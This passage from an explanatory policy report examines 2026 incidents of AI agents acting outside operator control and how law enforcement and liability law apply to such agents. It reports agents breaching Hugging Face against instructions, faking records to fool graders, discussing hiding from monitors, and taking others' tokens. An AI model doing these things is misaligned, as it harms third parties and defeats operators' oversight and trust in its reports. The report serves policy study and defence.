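| Hugging Face, July | Yes; no human directed the attack | No; OpenAI paid for the compute | No copies of the model; messages and tools outlasted individual agents | Yes; agents changed methods and shared new tools |
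| German wiki, spring to early July | Yes | No | No copies; agents kept a backup of their messages | Some; agents responded to deletions |
| RubyGems, May | Yes | No | None reported | Some; agents used the platform in ways nobody had intended |
| Test currency, June | Yes | No; the agent paid one fee with another person's tokens | None reported | Some; the agent took tokens after failing to get free ones |
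| Anthropic's first three cases, from April | Yes | No; one model tried to access money | None reported | Not reported |
| AISI, July | Yes | No | None reported | Some; the agent used fake accounts to press its case |

All the agents acted without real-time supervision, and most changed their methods when something didn't work. None supported itself or needed to, because their operators were paying.

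An attack on this scale could be expensive. METR describes most of the transcripts as very long, often many millions of tokens. If they averaged five million tokens, the transcripts of 1,200 agents would cost $48,000 at $8 per million tokens, Claude Fable 5.2's price for input. The total could be higher, because output costs more and agents may have to read the same text repeatedly. The attack on Hugging Face earned nothing, so a self-sovereign agent attempting it would have had to pay from savings.

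The most important gap is in persistence. As Dean Ball points out, the Hugging Face agents neither copied their weights nor sought compute of their own. They used outside machines, including one that a customer had rented from the cloud company Modal, but only to relay traffic, store data and run commands. The models kept running on OpenAI's hardware, so OpenAI could stop them.

The agents may still have been able to copy a model, since agents in Palisade Research's tests installed one on a vulnerable server. Palisade's agents had instructions to do it, whereas a copy on a Hugging Face server would not have helped the others pass ExploitGym. An agent with the same skills and an instruction to survive might have used its access differently. METR's investigation did not cover whether the agents would have done more serious harm in other circumstances.

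### Negligence or loss of control

Newspapers and researchers called these agents "rogue", but people disagreed about the word. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told Tuquero that agents may "go rogue" when they take actions their instructions did not explicitly outline. This definition is very broad, since people use agents so that they don't have to spell out every action.

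One of Tuquero's examples shows the difficulty. In August a man told his AI assistant to book a gym class, and it booked him into classes weeks beyond the permitted limit. He had also asked it to move him up a waiting list, according to Axios, and it did so by removing a stranger from the list. The assistant was pursuing what he wanted, but he had not asked for that method, and it was unfair to the stranger.

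For some readers, "rogue" also implies that an agent has developed desires of its own. Fortune (2026) objects to this implication in the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI had deliberately reduced the guardrails and given the models the goal of scoring well on a hacking test. Russell compares the agents to a chess program that beats him, and Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon University says sentience is not among the reasons an agent goes rogue. The word still applies in the narrower sense of acting against the operator's wishes, because OpenAI had instructed the agents to use only the specified weakness, and they discussed this restriction at length while trying to get around it.

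The computer scientist Vishal Misra and the security researcher Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade see poor containment and negligence in the Hugging Face case. Considerable evidence supports this view. OpenAI trained a model for persistence and for working with other agents, gave many copies of it impossible tasks and removed the usual filters. It then let a test continue after an alert, and restarted testing two days after finding that agents had taken over a server. OpenAI concluded in its report that the guardrails in its public products would have detected the attack as unsafe. Once it understood what had happened, OpenAI blocked all outgoing network traffic from the research system where the agents ran, at least at first. It could therefore have contained the agents more strictly from the start, though this would have hindered its research somewhat.

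Negligence let the agents reach Hugging Face, but it doesn't explain why so many of them attacked it. Of 533 agents active on the message board around the time the attack began, over 90% quickly joined in. METR found that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined because they expected the research to be useful and were inclined to help other agents. An agent that cared only about its own score would have had little reason to join experiments that might ruin that score. Incidents at several companies also suggest that the behaviour isn't limited to one badly run test, although those companies may all have been careless in similar ways.

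Others see the incident as an early loss of control. The Center for AI Safety considers it a demonstration of misalignment, meaning the models pursued a goal in ways their makers did not want, and expects AI to improve faster than the security meant to contain it. OpenAI itself calls the incident a "warning shot" for the company and the world. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that the next time will be different because the AI will be smarter. Future AI may also be harder to monitor, since OpenAI found that the written reasoning of Astra, its next model, revealed substantially less about possible misbehaviour than its predecessor's.

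This reading explains the behaviour that negligence does not, including the agents' attempts to falsify records of their own actions. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts that METR examined contained faked entries. But all the faked entries it found were small tests, and in the cases it saw, the agents said they aimed to fool the automatic grader, not people. The agents on the wiki did discuss hiding from human monitors, so some of OpenAI's agents may have been trying to deceive people too.

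The loss-of-control reading is harder to reconcile with how the episode ended. OpenAI lost track of its agents for days, but once it knew what they were doing, it could still stop the test and lock away the weights. The agents had worked hard for a test score but, as far as anyone has reported, had done very little to keep themselves running.

The two readings are compatible. If carelessness was the main cause, better test environments should make such incidents rare at AI companies, but if the models' behaviour was the main cause, better containment will help only until a more capable model gets past it. The first reading offers little reassurance about self-sovereign agents, because a person who deliberately releases an agent onto the internet doesn't intend to contain it. What the agent does then depends on its goal, how readily its model breaks rules, and what outsiders can do to stop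 it.

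## How online crime is policed, and what fails when there is no operator

Before a court can punish an online crime, somebody has to report it, investigators have to work out who did it, and a country with jurisdiction has to get hold of the culprit, or at least the culprit's property. Most cases fail early in this process, even when the criminal is human.

The FBI received more than a million complaints of online crime in 2025, with reported losses of $20.87 billion, 26% more than the year before. TechTarget's *The prosecution gap* compares these figures with a US Sentencing Commission count of 2,590 people sentenced in federal courts between 2014 and 2021 for offences involving hacking, cryptocurrency or the dark web. That is about 324 people a year, or roughly one for every 3,000 complaints at the 2025 rate. The comparison is crude because the years differ, one convicted person may have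 had thousands of victims, and the count probably omits some online fraudsters. Third Way's *The Need for Better Metrics on Cybercrime* gives an older but more direct estimate that less than 1% of cyber incidents lead to an arrest, though it warns that the data are incomplete.

Figures for England and Wales are similar. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Justice System Failing Cybercrime Victims, Cyber Helpline Finds*, only about 1.7 million of the more than five million people affected each year go to the police, and fewer than 1% of reported cases end in a charge or summons. This means at most about one victim in 300 sees somebody charged.

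### Whether anyone reports the crime

The Cyber Helpline, the charity behind the British figures, found that 36% of cybercrime victims report to the police, compared with 79% of victims of offline crime. According to SecureWorld, police close 87% of cybercrime cases without investigating them.

Small losses are probably part of the reason. The FBI's *Reported Crimes in Cyberspace, NIBRS 2024* (2026) covers 155,698 incidents recorded by American police forces. The average value of the property stolen was $19,257, but the median was about $368. An agent could collect about $10,000 by taking $368 from each of 27 people in different countries, and perhaps no police force would consider the case worth opening. Human fraudsters already work this way, and an agent could do it more cheaply.

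Victims would notice little difference if the fraudster were a self-sovereign agent, since a false invoice looks the same whoever sends it. But police would lose another source of reports, because nobody reviews the records of an agent that has no operator. Several of the 2026 incidents, including the theft of test cryptocurrency and Anthropic's first three intrusions, came to light because AI companies reviewed their own records.

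Investigators would therefore depend more heavily on victims' records. Hugging Face kept a detailed log, but Dana Simberkoff of the security company AvePoint told TechTarget that many organisations aren't prepared to preserve the evidence needed for attribution or prosecution.

### Working out who did it

Detectives pursuing a human hacker look for links between the crime and the hacker's ordinary life, such as a reused email address or a transfer to a bank account. An agent has no ordinary life, so this method can lead only to the person who launched it or to people it has paid.

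It is already hard to tell who controls an AI agent. Csernatoni and Pawlak give the example of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026. Within days it had more than 1.5 million agent accounts, controlled by only 17,000 people, an average of nearly 90 each. The agents often showed no sign of who controlled them. Csernatoni and Pawlak also warn that AI systems can generate false clues, which makes mistaken attribution more likely.

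An investigator who finds no operator can't be sure whether none exists or the operator is well hidden, just as a wallet looks the same whether its owner is dead or asleep. Police could waste years looking for somebody who died before the crime. A criminal who does control an agent would also have good reason to claim that it acted alone. TechRadar's *When the attacker has no human left to catch* rejects that excuse for companies that build and test agents, but the argument helps only after somebody has identified the company.

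An agent is easier to trace than a human thief in one respect, because it has to keep paying for servers and inference, whereas a thief can leave stolen bitcoin untouched for years. Each payment creates a record, and investigators could use several payments from one wallet to show that fifty apparently separate frauds were the work of the same agent. This might be enough to freeze its money or close its accounts, even though the police would have nobody to arrest.

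### Getting help from other countries

Even when police identify a suspect, they may be unable to arrest him. The United States has no extradition treaty with dozens of countries, including Russia and China. In May 2024 American prosecutors indicted Dmitry Khoroshev as the alleged administrator of LockBit, a ransomware group that has taken more than $500 million from over 2,500 victims. Investigators believe he is still in Russia. Nobody at the top of the group has gone to prison, so for LockBit's victims the immediate result is much the same as if an AI agent had robbed them.

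Requests for electronic evidence from another country can also take months or years, according to The Jakarta Post's *Indonesia can't afford to sit out the first cybercrime treaty* (2026). In Palisade Research's demonstration, copies of an AI model spread from Canada to three other countries in less than three hours. If an agent moved to a new country every week, it would have moved about a dozen times by the time a three-month request was completed. Criminals already spread their servers across countries that don't cooperate with one another, and an agent could do the same by renting servers wherever the checks were weakest.

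Two treaties are meant to speed up this kind of cooperation. The older one, the Council of Europe's Budapest Convention, has been in force since July 2004, according to Digital Watch's *Ad Hoc Committee on Cybercrime*. It requires its members to outlaw a common list of computer crimes and help one another investigate them. It had 82 parties in June 2026, not including Russia or China. A newer protocol on electronic evidence had another 48 signatories but only four parties, one fewer than it needs to take effect, according to the Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026).

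The other is the United Nations Convention against Cybercrime, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024. Propp (2026), in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*, reports that 96 countries had signed it by 4 December 2026, but the United States had not. The convention takes effect only after 40 countries ratify it, and three have. Overheid.nl's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*, a Dutch government record, lists them as Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam, which ratified it between February and April 2026. Talks in January on how members will run their meetings broke down over the role of outside groups, according to Anjum and Abdalla (2026) in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?*

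The UN convention's drafters assumed a human or corporate offender. The final text, reproduced in the European Commission's *Annex 3 to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025), requires countries to outlaw hacking "when committed intentionally". For fraud, it requires a dishonest intent to gain something "for oneself or for another person". Courts may well decide that software cannot have such an intent. If investigators also found that no human had intended the crime, it might fall outside the convention. Even if the convention did apply, its extradition articles would be useless without a person to extradite.

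Other parts of the convention could still help. Police start many investigations without a suspect, and a request for another country's help must identify the person concerned only "where possible and appropriate". Every member must keep a contact point open day and night. If one country asks another to preserve stored data, the other must keep it for at least 60 days.

The convention's definition of "electronic data" includes programs, so police could seize an agent as data. Each member must give its authorities the power to search computers in its territory, copy the data on them, and remove the data or make it inaccessible. With these powers a country could delete a copy of an agent from a server within its borders, but the convention gives it no right to do so on a server abroad.

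Confiscating money is harder. The convention requires members to make it possible to confiscate the proceeds of the listed crimes, including virtual assets. But a court normally confiscates proceeds after convicting somebody, and it can't convict an agent with no operator. The convention asks members only to "consider" allowing confiscation without a conviction when the offender has died, fled or is absent, "or in other appropriate cases". If an agent's operator intended the crime but has since died, the operator might count as the dead offender. If the agent turned to crime without its operator intending it, the case would have to count as one of the "other appropriate cases".

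### Seizing servers when there is nobody to arrest

When police can't reach the criminals, they go after the servers, websites and stolen money. In February 2024 police dismantled LockBit's servers across ten countries, and ransom payments to the group fell by 79% in the following months. But people who remain free can rebuild. Europol, the European Union's police agency, found that replacement infrastructure appears within weeks of each takedown, according to TechTarget. Help Net Security's *Operation Endgame malware takedown turns up over 6 million stolen logins* (2026) reports that in November 2026 police in nine countries took 102 servers from StealC, a password-stealing operation they had already targeted in June.

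Police therefore try to pursue the operators at the same time. In March 2026, American authorities moved against the control systems of four botnets while Canadian and German authorities acted against individuals who ran them, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Authorities disrupt world's largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks*. A self-sovereign agent does its own rebuilding, so police would have no operator to pursue. The takedown alone would have to remove copies faster than new ones start.

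The closest precedents are malicious programs that spread without their makers' help. The Conficker worm appeared in November 2008 and infected millions of Windows computers. Every day each infected machine generated a list of 250 web addresses and checked them for instructions, so the worm's makers could control the machines by registering just one. Microsoft joined security researchers and the organisations that manage internet addresses to register or block the addresses first. The makers responded with a version that generated 50,000 addresses a day, and the group persuaded registries around the world to block those too.

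This mostly worked. The worm's creators reached some machines by another route, but they never made full use of the network they had built. In its review, the group counted this as its main success and the clean-up as its main failure, because millions of computers remained infected. Hundreds of thousands still were a decade after the worm appeared. Microsoft offered a $250,000 reward for information leading to the creators' arrest and conviction, but no one has been convicted of writing the worm.

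A more recent example is Sality, a Russia-based botnet that had run since 2003. It included up to a million machines at its peak, according to The Brussels Times' *Years-long Europol-backed effort dismantles global botnet controlling 1m devices* (2026). Europol had worked against it since 2017, but the decisive operation came only on 31 August 2026. Infected machines passed instructions directly to one another, so there was no central server to seize. The program also embedded itself in other files and spread when people shared them. In TechCentral.ie's *International effort shuts down long-running Sality botnet*, the security firm CrowdStrike said that infections regenerated without "any active effort from the operator".

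The Sality botnet was vulnerable because its machines trusted one another without checking who was on the network. Infosecurity Magazine's *International Operation Disrupts Sality P2P Botnet* explains that each machine kept a list of reliable contacts, tested them every 40 minutes and dropped any that stopped answering. Investigators replaced the genuine contacts on these lists with their own computers. Authorities in the United States, Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania also took over Sality's web addresses. The infected machines still carry the program, but they now report to CrowdStrike. The Shadowserver Foundation, a nonprofit, uses these reports to help internet providers and national agencies find and clean the machines.

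Conficker and Sality could spread by themselves, but they depended on their makers for new orders, and investigators beat them by intercepting those orders. That method would not stop a self-sovereign agent, which decides for itself what to do next. Defenders would have to remove every copy, a task the Conficker group never finished and the Sality investigators have only begun. An agent at level 4 might also notice an attack like the one on Sality and change its software to prevent another.

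An AI agent depends on outside services far more than a botnet does. The Sality botnet ran unnoticed on ordinary computers and paid for nothing. A hosting company can shut down an agent that rents its hardware, and a model provider can close the account of one that buys inference. A few cloud companies could remove fifty rented copies much more easily than thousands of householders could clean their own machines. Defenders would lose some of this advantage if agents learned to run on hijacked household devices, as Anthropic expects small models to do.

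### What a threat means to an agent

Punishment is supposed to prevent crimes as well as answer them. The economist Gary Becker set out the standard model of how it does so in *Crime and Punishment: An Economic Approach* (1968). Becker assumed that people considering a crime weigh its likely costs and benefits as they would with any other decision. In a simplified version, the law deters a crime when

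p × f > G

where p is the chance of punishment, f is what the punishment would cost the offender, and G is the gain from the crime. Suppose the gain is $10,000 and the chance of punishment is 1%. A person would pay $500,000 to avoid prison, while an agent has $2,000 that the authorities could seize.

| | Person | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Cost if caught | $500,000 | $2,000 |
| Expected cost at a 1% chance | $5,000 | $20 |
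| Chance of punishment needed to deter | More than 2% | No chance is high enough |
| Chance needed if the $10,000 is also taken back | Just under 2% | More than 83% |

A 1% chance of punishment deters neither the person nor the agent, which is consistent with the amount of online crime that people already commit. Governments could deter the person by slightly more than doubling that chance, or by leaving it at 1% and threatening a sentence that the person would pay more than $1 million to avoid. In Becker's model, severity can substitute for certainty in this way, and it is often cheaper to provide. Neither change would deter the agent, because a court can't take more than the agent has, and the agent can keep its seizable balance low by spending its income quickly or hiding it.

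For the great majority of victims, enforcement would change little, because fewer than one case in a hundred leads to an arrest now. With self-sovereign agents the figure would be zero. But a human criminal remains at risk of arrest for years. Sébastien Raoult, a member of the ShinyHunters group, went to prison in the United States after Morocco extradited him, and Khoroshev could face arrest if he travelled to a country that cooperates with the United States. A change of government or a new treaty can also make it possible to arrest a suspect. An agent with no operator would face no such risk, even if the police got much better at catching people.

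An agent also might not respond to a threat of punishment at all. To respond, it would have to know about the threat, recognize that it applied to its plans and have a goal that the punishment would hinder. An agent that sought steady revenue might meet all three conditions, but one that pursued some other goal and didn't care whether it kept running would not.

The 2026 incidents provide only indirect evidence about whether threats would deter a self-sovereign agent. In AISI's replays, telling a model that its target was a real person did not make it attack less often, but that warning was about harm to someone else rather than to the model. Some of OpenAI's agents joined experiments that could ruin their own scores because the results might help other agents. If copies of a self-sovereign agent behaved similarly, the threat of losing one copy would do little to deter the agent.

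An agent with fifty copies might make the $32 weekly surplus from the earlier example on each one. If a host removed one copy and the agent took a week to replace it, the agent would lose $32 plus the cost of starting again. If the authorities removed all fifty for good, it would lose $1,600 a week, or about $83,000 over a year. For an agent that looked a year ahead, a 13% chance of that loss would outweigh a $10,000 gain. A threat to remove every copy together might therefore deter the agent, but police would need to be able to find and remove them all, which they have not been able to do with botnets.

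Taking back the proceeds is more promising because it doesn't depend on fear of punishment. An agent that tracks its income and does more of whatever pays best would move away from fraud if fraud stopped paying, even if it had no information about the law. The FBI's Recovery Asset Team froze $679 million in 2025 after victims reported quickly, and it reports a 58% success rate for its procedure. If police recovered 58% of an agent's takings on average, a $10,000 fraud would be worth $4,200. But the $679 million is only about 3% of reported losses, so police are far from recovering that share. Cryptocurrency in a wallet that only the agent controls would be harder to recover, unless an issuer agreed to freeze it.

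### Four rehearsals of a larger crisis

If there were only a few small frauds, police would have time to learn. RAND, an American policy research organisation, has tested how officials might cope without that time. It ran an exercise called "Robot Insurgency" four times over two months, starting in spring 2025, which Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) describe in *Infinite Potential*.

Each run lasted about two hours. Between 11 and 14 participants played the president's most senior national security advisers, and a facilitator played the National Security Advisor. In the first half, they learned of a cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knew who was responsible. The second half was set one week later, after investigators had traced the attack to uncontrolled AI agents, which were spreading through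 the world's computer systems and taking over factories. The agents had no known motive and did not communicate.

Attribution caused the most difficulty. If China was responsible, participants considered the attack an act of war and wanted to prepare for Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If an AI agent was responsible, they wanted China's help to lock down networks before it spread. They thought it would be very hard to do both, so a wrong guess in the first week could have ruined the response needed in the second. They found some measures that made sense whoever was to blame, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

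Once they knew that AI agents were responsible, participants found that they lacked most of what they needed:

- They did not know which systems to unplug first, or whether the government could shut down selected machines without shutting down all of them.
- They had no quick way to analyse an AI model, and many noted that the people who could do so mostly work for private companies.
- They wanted to attack the agents but did not know how. Their suggestions ranged from isolating one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area.
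- Participants in one run pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the telephone and internet systems they would need to coordinate any response.

Many participants thought an effective response might be nearly impossible by then. This result depends heavily on RAND's scenario, in which the agents were already almost everywhere. The exercises also recorded what participants believed the government could do, without testing its actual abilities. Only the fourth group consisted entirely of current or former officials, while the third had one official among twelve people.

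The participants' requests are still informative because they match the weak points in ordinary enforcement. They wanted faster attribution, takedowns aimed at particular machines, and channels to other governments set up before the crisis began. They also asked for ways to deter other countries from exploiting the chaos, a means of counterattacking the agents, and a better understanding of the agents' goals. They would have needed that understanding before they could make any threat against the agents.

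## Who is legally answerable for what the agent does

Courts give orders to legal persons, meaning humans and organisations such as companies. Software is neither, so when an AI agent causes harm, courts look for a person or organisation connected with it. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) lists the usual candidates: the developer that trained the model, the vendor that built it into a product, the business that gave the agent a task and credentials, and the employee who started it.

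In the law of agency, an agent is a person who acts for a principal. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, point out that an AI agent is fundamentally software, and advise against directly applying rules written for human agents to it. Under the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law, a program is an instrument of whoever uses it. Companies therefore lose a defense they sometimes have when an employee causes harm, which is that the employee was acting for his own purposes. In 2024 Air Canada told a Canadian tribunal that its website chatbot was in effect a separate entity, responsible for its own wrong answer. The tribunal held the airline to what the chatbot had told the customer.

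A victim can usually sue without proving that anyone meant harm. A business may be negligent if it failed to use reasonable safeguards with an agent it should have known was risky. Victims can also claim product liability, and in 2025 a federal court in Florida allowed such claims to proceed against the chatbot company Character Technologies. Companies also use contracts to shift liability. According to Dickinson Wright, one big AI provider's terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. But a stranger whose server the agent damaged could still sue the provider, because they never agreed to those terms.

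### Intent and authorisation in hacking law

Criminal law is harder to apply, because most computer crimes require a guilty state of mind. The main American hacking law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, set out its most relevant offences:

- intentionally accessing a protected computer without authorisation and obtaining information;
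- accessing one without authorisation and with intent to defraud;
- knowingly transmitting code and so intentionally causing damage;
- intentionally accessing a protected computer without authorisation and recklessly causing damage.

Almost any computer connected to the internet counts as "protected".

Courts have found authorisation easier to deal with than intent. Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company whose browser, Comet, logged in to Amazon accounts with customers' passwords and shopped for them. The customers had consented, but Amazon had told Perplexity to stop. A court found Amazon likely to succeed on some of its claims and granted a preliminary injunction, which is on hold while Perplexity appeals. Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) observes that the court applied the existing rules on access and did not require that a human direct each login. If the decision stands, an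 agent's operator cannot rely on a user's permission once the owner of the computer has refused access.

Alston & Bird distinguishes three situations when considering intent. If a user tells an agent to break into a company, the agent is the user's tool, and the user has the required intent. If the user gives a vague instruction, such as to get certain data by any means, the case may depend on how foreseeable a break-in was. The hardest case is an agent that breaks in when neither its developer nor its operator intended or expected it to. There may then be an unauthorised intrusion but nobody who had the state of mind that makes it a crime.

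Prosecutors have two ways to narrow this gap. One is the doctrine of wilful blindness, under which people who deliberately avoid learning a fact can be treated as knowing it. This could cover a company that deliberately never asked how its agents got their results. The other is the offence of recklessly causing damage. Cohen and colleagues argue that a company might commit it by testing a capable model with its safeguards switched off while leaving it some connection to the outside world. But recklessness is enough only for the damage. Prosecutors would still have to prove that somebody intentionally accessed the computer without authorisation, so the argument works only if a court infers that intention from the decision to run the test.

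The Hugging Face intrusion shows how hard such a case could be to decide. OpenAI told its agents to attack test programs, and nobody told them to attack another company. However, Alston & Bird says that ignored warnings and disabled safety controls could affect the legal analysis. OpenAI had switched off its filters and received several warnings in the six weeks before the attack. No court has yet decided how to measure intent when the intruder is an AI system.

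The same difficulty affects private lawsuits under the CFAA, because a victim with losses of at least $5,000 can sue but has to show that somebody violated the Act. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, proposed at a Senate hearing in September 2026 that Congress let people sue developers and deployers whenever an agent commits a cyberattack. According to LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, Ohm also recommended strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, for deaths and serious injuries. California has already made a smaller change, under which a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI generally cannot avoid civil liability solely by arguing that the AI acted autonomously.

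### What authorities did after the summer of 2026

The state officials who acted against OpenAI mostly avoided the problem of intent by using consumer-protection and nuisance law. In August a coalition of state attorneys general wrote to Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, that OpenAI "may have violated State and federal law", including laws on consumer protection and data privacy (City & State PA, 2026). The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* presents the incident as a failure to test and deploy the technology responsibly.

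California opened an investigation in September, served a subpoena in October and sued OpenAI on 16 November. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the attack "entirely foreseeable", as Lecher (2026) reports in *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*. The state claims that OpenAI broke the Unfair Competition Law by misleading the public about safety and letting its agents enter other people's systems. It also claims that OpenAI's testing was a public nuisance, a wrong that affects a community or a considerable number of people. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified.

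California wants penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The complaint says OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If the court counted 80 of those cases as one violation each, the two named OpenAI entities would owe $400,000 between them. If it counted each of the roughly 17,000 actions in the Hugging Face attack, they would owe $85 million. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the state also wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones. These remedies may matter more than the penalties.

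Two other lawsuits rely on similar theories. Florida sued OpenAI and Altman personally, and asked the court to bar new models that lack safety guardrails approved by a third party. The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology sued under California's computer-access law and its Unfair Competition Law.

All these plaintiffs knew whom to sue. In *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work*, Lopez (2026), who founded the AI Rights Institute, notes that the state had a defendant in the California case because the agents belonged to OpenAI. Lopez contrasts this with an agent that no longer belongs to anyone. Where the usual legal theories fail against such an agent depends on how it lost its operator.

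### Removing the operator one step at a time

If a known person built the agent for fraud and released it on purpose, the law is straightforward. Federal law punishes anyone who wilfully "causes an act to be done" that would be a crime if they did it themselves, and whatever carries out the act need not be a person. Giving up control of the agent afterwards would not undo the crime.

The closest precedent for a program running without its maker is the Morris worm. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that copied itself across university, government and military computers. He hadn't meant to cause damage, but an appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991 because prosecutors only had to prove that he intended the unauthorised access. Morris had written the program to enter other people's computers. If someone released an agent with only the instruction to earn steady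 revenue, and it later started hacking, prosecutors would have to rely on foreseeability or wilful blindness instead.

A civil claim for negligence would be much stronger. The releaser chose to put an agent online with no way to stop it, and anyone who had read about the events of 2026 would know that agents sometimes break into computer systems. But the releaser probably could not pay the damages. A student who spent $500 on launching an agent, for example, could not compensate the victims of a $5 million fraud.

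**Nobody knows who released the agent.** The same charges and claims apply, but there is no known defendant. American procedure allows a plaintiff to sue before identifying one. California's complaint against OpenAI names 100 unidentified "Does", whose real names the state can substitute later. A plaintiff must still find a defendant to collect any money, and a private claim under the CFAA expires two years after the intrusion or the discovery of the damage.

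Victims might sue the companies that rented the agent its servers or sold it inference. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the US Supreme Court held that a company is not liable for aiding criminals merely because they use its general service. It must have consciously and culpably participated in the wrongdoing. A host that rented the agent a server on its normal terms would probably not be liable, but a host that made special arrangements for an agent it knew to be committing fraud would be more likely to be.

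Civil forfeiture needs no defendant because the government sues the property itself. Prosecutors could therefore bring a case against the bitcoin in an agent's wallet, but winning would not give them the key to the wallet.

An operator who has died cannot be prosecuted. Civil claims can generally continue against the estate, but most estates close within a few years, and the agent may do its worst damage after that. Victims would also have to show that the operator did something wrong while alive, such as failing to arrange for someone to switch the agent off. An heir who knew about the agent and kept collecting its profits would be easier to hold liable, since a court could treat the heir as the agent's new operator.

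An operator who is alive but has lost control of an agent remains answerable for how that happened. The important evidence would be what the operator knew while they could still stop the agent. A company that lost control despite careful precautions might be neither reckless nor negligent, and the victims would then bear the loss unless the law imposed strict liability. The common law imposes it on people who keep dangerous wild animals. A court would have to extend that rule a long way to cover software, but the reasoning is similar, since whoever introduces an unusual danger is liable for the harm it causes, however careful they were.

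**The copy has changed over many generations.** Qu and colleagues expect that harmful acts will become increasingly difficult to trace to a particular person as an agent's descendants adapt. Suppose investigators have a 90% chance of proving each link between a copy and its parent, independently of the other links. They would have a 48% chance of proving a chain of seven links and a 12% chance of proving one of twenty. An agent that produced a new generation every week would reach twenty generations in less than five months. Payments on a public blockchain could make the links easier to prove, particularly if each copy funded the next.

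Even if the agent's ancestry is proved, the releaser could argue that the twentieth generation is no longer what he released. A victim could answer that the releaser should have expected an agent designed to rewrite itself to change. The victim has the better argument in a negligence case, but the releaser probably does in a criminal case, because the prosecution must prove what he intended and the intrusion may use methods that didn't exist when he last saw the agent.

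### The AI Agent Accountability Act and related bills

On 1 October 2026 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* describes how it would extend the CFAA to two groups:

- *Operators* would be liable if they knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused hacking damage or loss.
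- *Developers* would be liable, criminally and civilly, if they knew or had reason to know that an agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place.

The US attorney general and state attorneys general could also sue to stop either group.

The developer rule would fill much of the gap in the CFAA, because "had reason to know" is far easier to prove than intent to break in. The operator rule is harder to interpret, because recklessness normally describes a person's state of mind and the summary applies it to the agent. Hawley's own outline applies it to users, who would be liable "when they deploy the agents in a reckless way", according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. He also said the bill would increase criminal penalties, and Murphy said company heads could face prison, but neither senator's published remarks give a maximum sentence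 or fine.

The bill is not law, and reports from the time disagree about whether the senators had introduced it. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, wrote on 1 October that they had, but LaCasse wrote the next day that they had announced plans to introduce it. Any bill this Congress has not passed by the end of its term on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

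Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Another House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order leading AI companies to shut down or slow dangerous models, with penalties of up to $20 million per violation (Washington Examiner, *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model*). Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it on 23 July (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026, *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue*).

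None of these bills would make an agent with no operator answerable. Hawley and Murphy's operator rule applies only when there is an operator. Their developer rule could still apply to the company that built the agent or perhaps its model, which would help if the agent had escaped from an American AI company. It would help much less if the agent ran on a foreign open-weight model that someone anonymous had retrained to stop refusing, because the developer could say that it had included reasonable safeguards and a stranger had removed them. A shutdown order could stop an agent that buys inference from the company receiving the order, but that company can't switch off weights that others have downloaded.

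### The European position

European hacking law has the same difficulty with intent. A 2013 EU directive requires member states to punish unauthorised access to computer systems "when committed intentionally". For civil claims, the EU has gone further than the United States by rewriting its law on defective products. The new Product Liability Directive expressly covers software, including AI, and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A victim must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts deciding whether a product is defective must consider its ability to keep learning after it is sold.

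The directive would not help most victims of the crimes that suit a self-sovereign agent. Only natural persons can claim, and only for injury or death, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data that they don't use professionally. A company that paid a false invoice could not claim, nor could a pensioner who lost her savings to an investment fraud, because the directive doesn't cover purely financial losses. A family whose photographs an agent had encrypted might have a claim if there was a manufacturer to sue. The directive also exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, which could rule out claims against a volunteer who published the agent's code.

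If victims cannot get compensation because nobody is liable under the EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive, member states may use existing national compensation schemes or set up new ones, but they are not required to. Victims whose losses the directive does not cover have to rely on each country's ordinary fault-based law. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have helped them obtain evidence and prove causation, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

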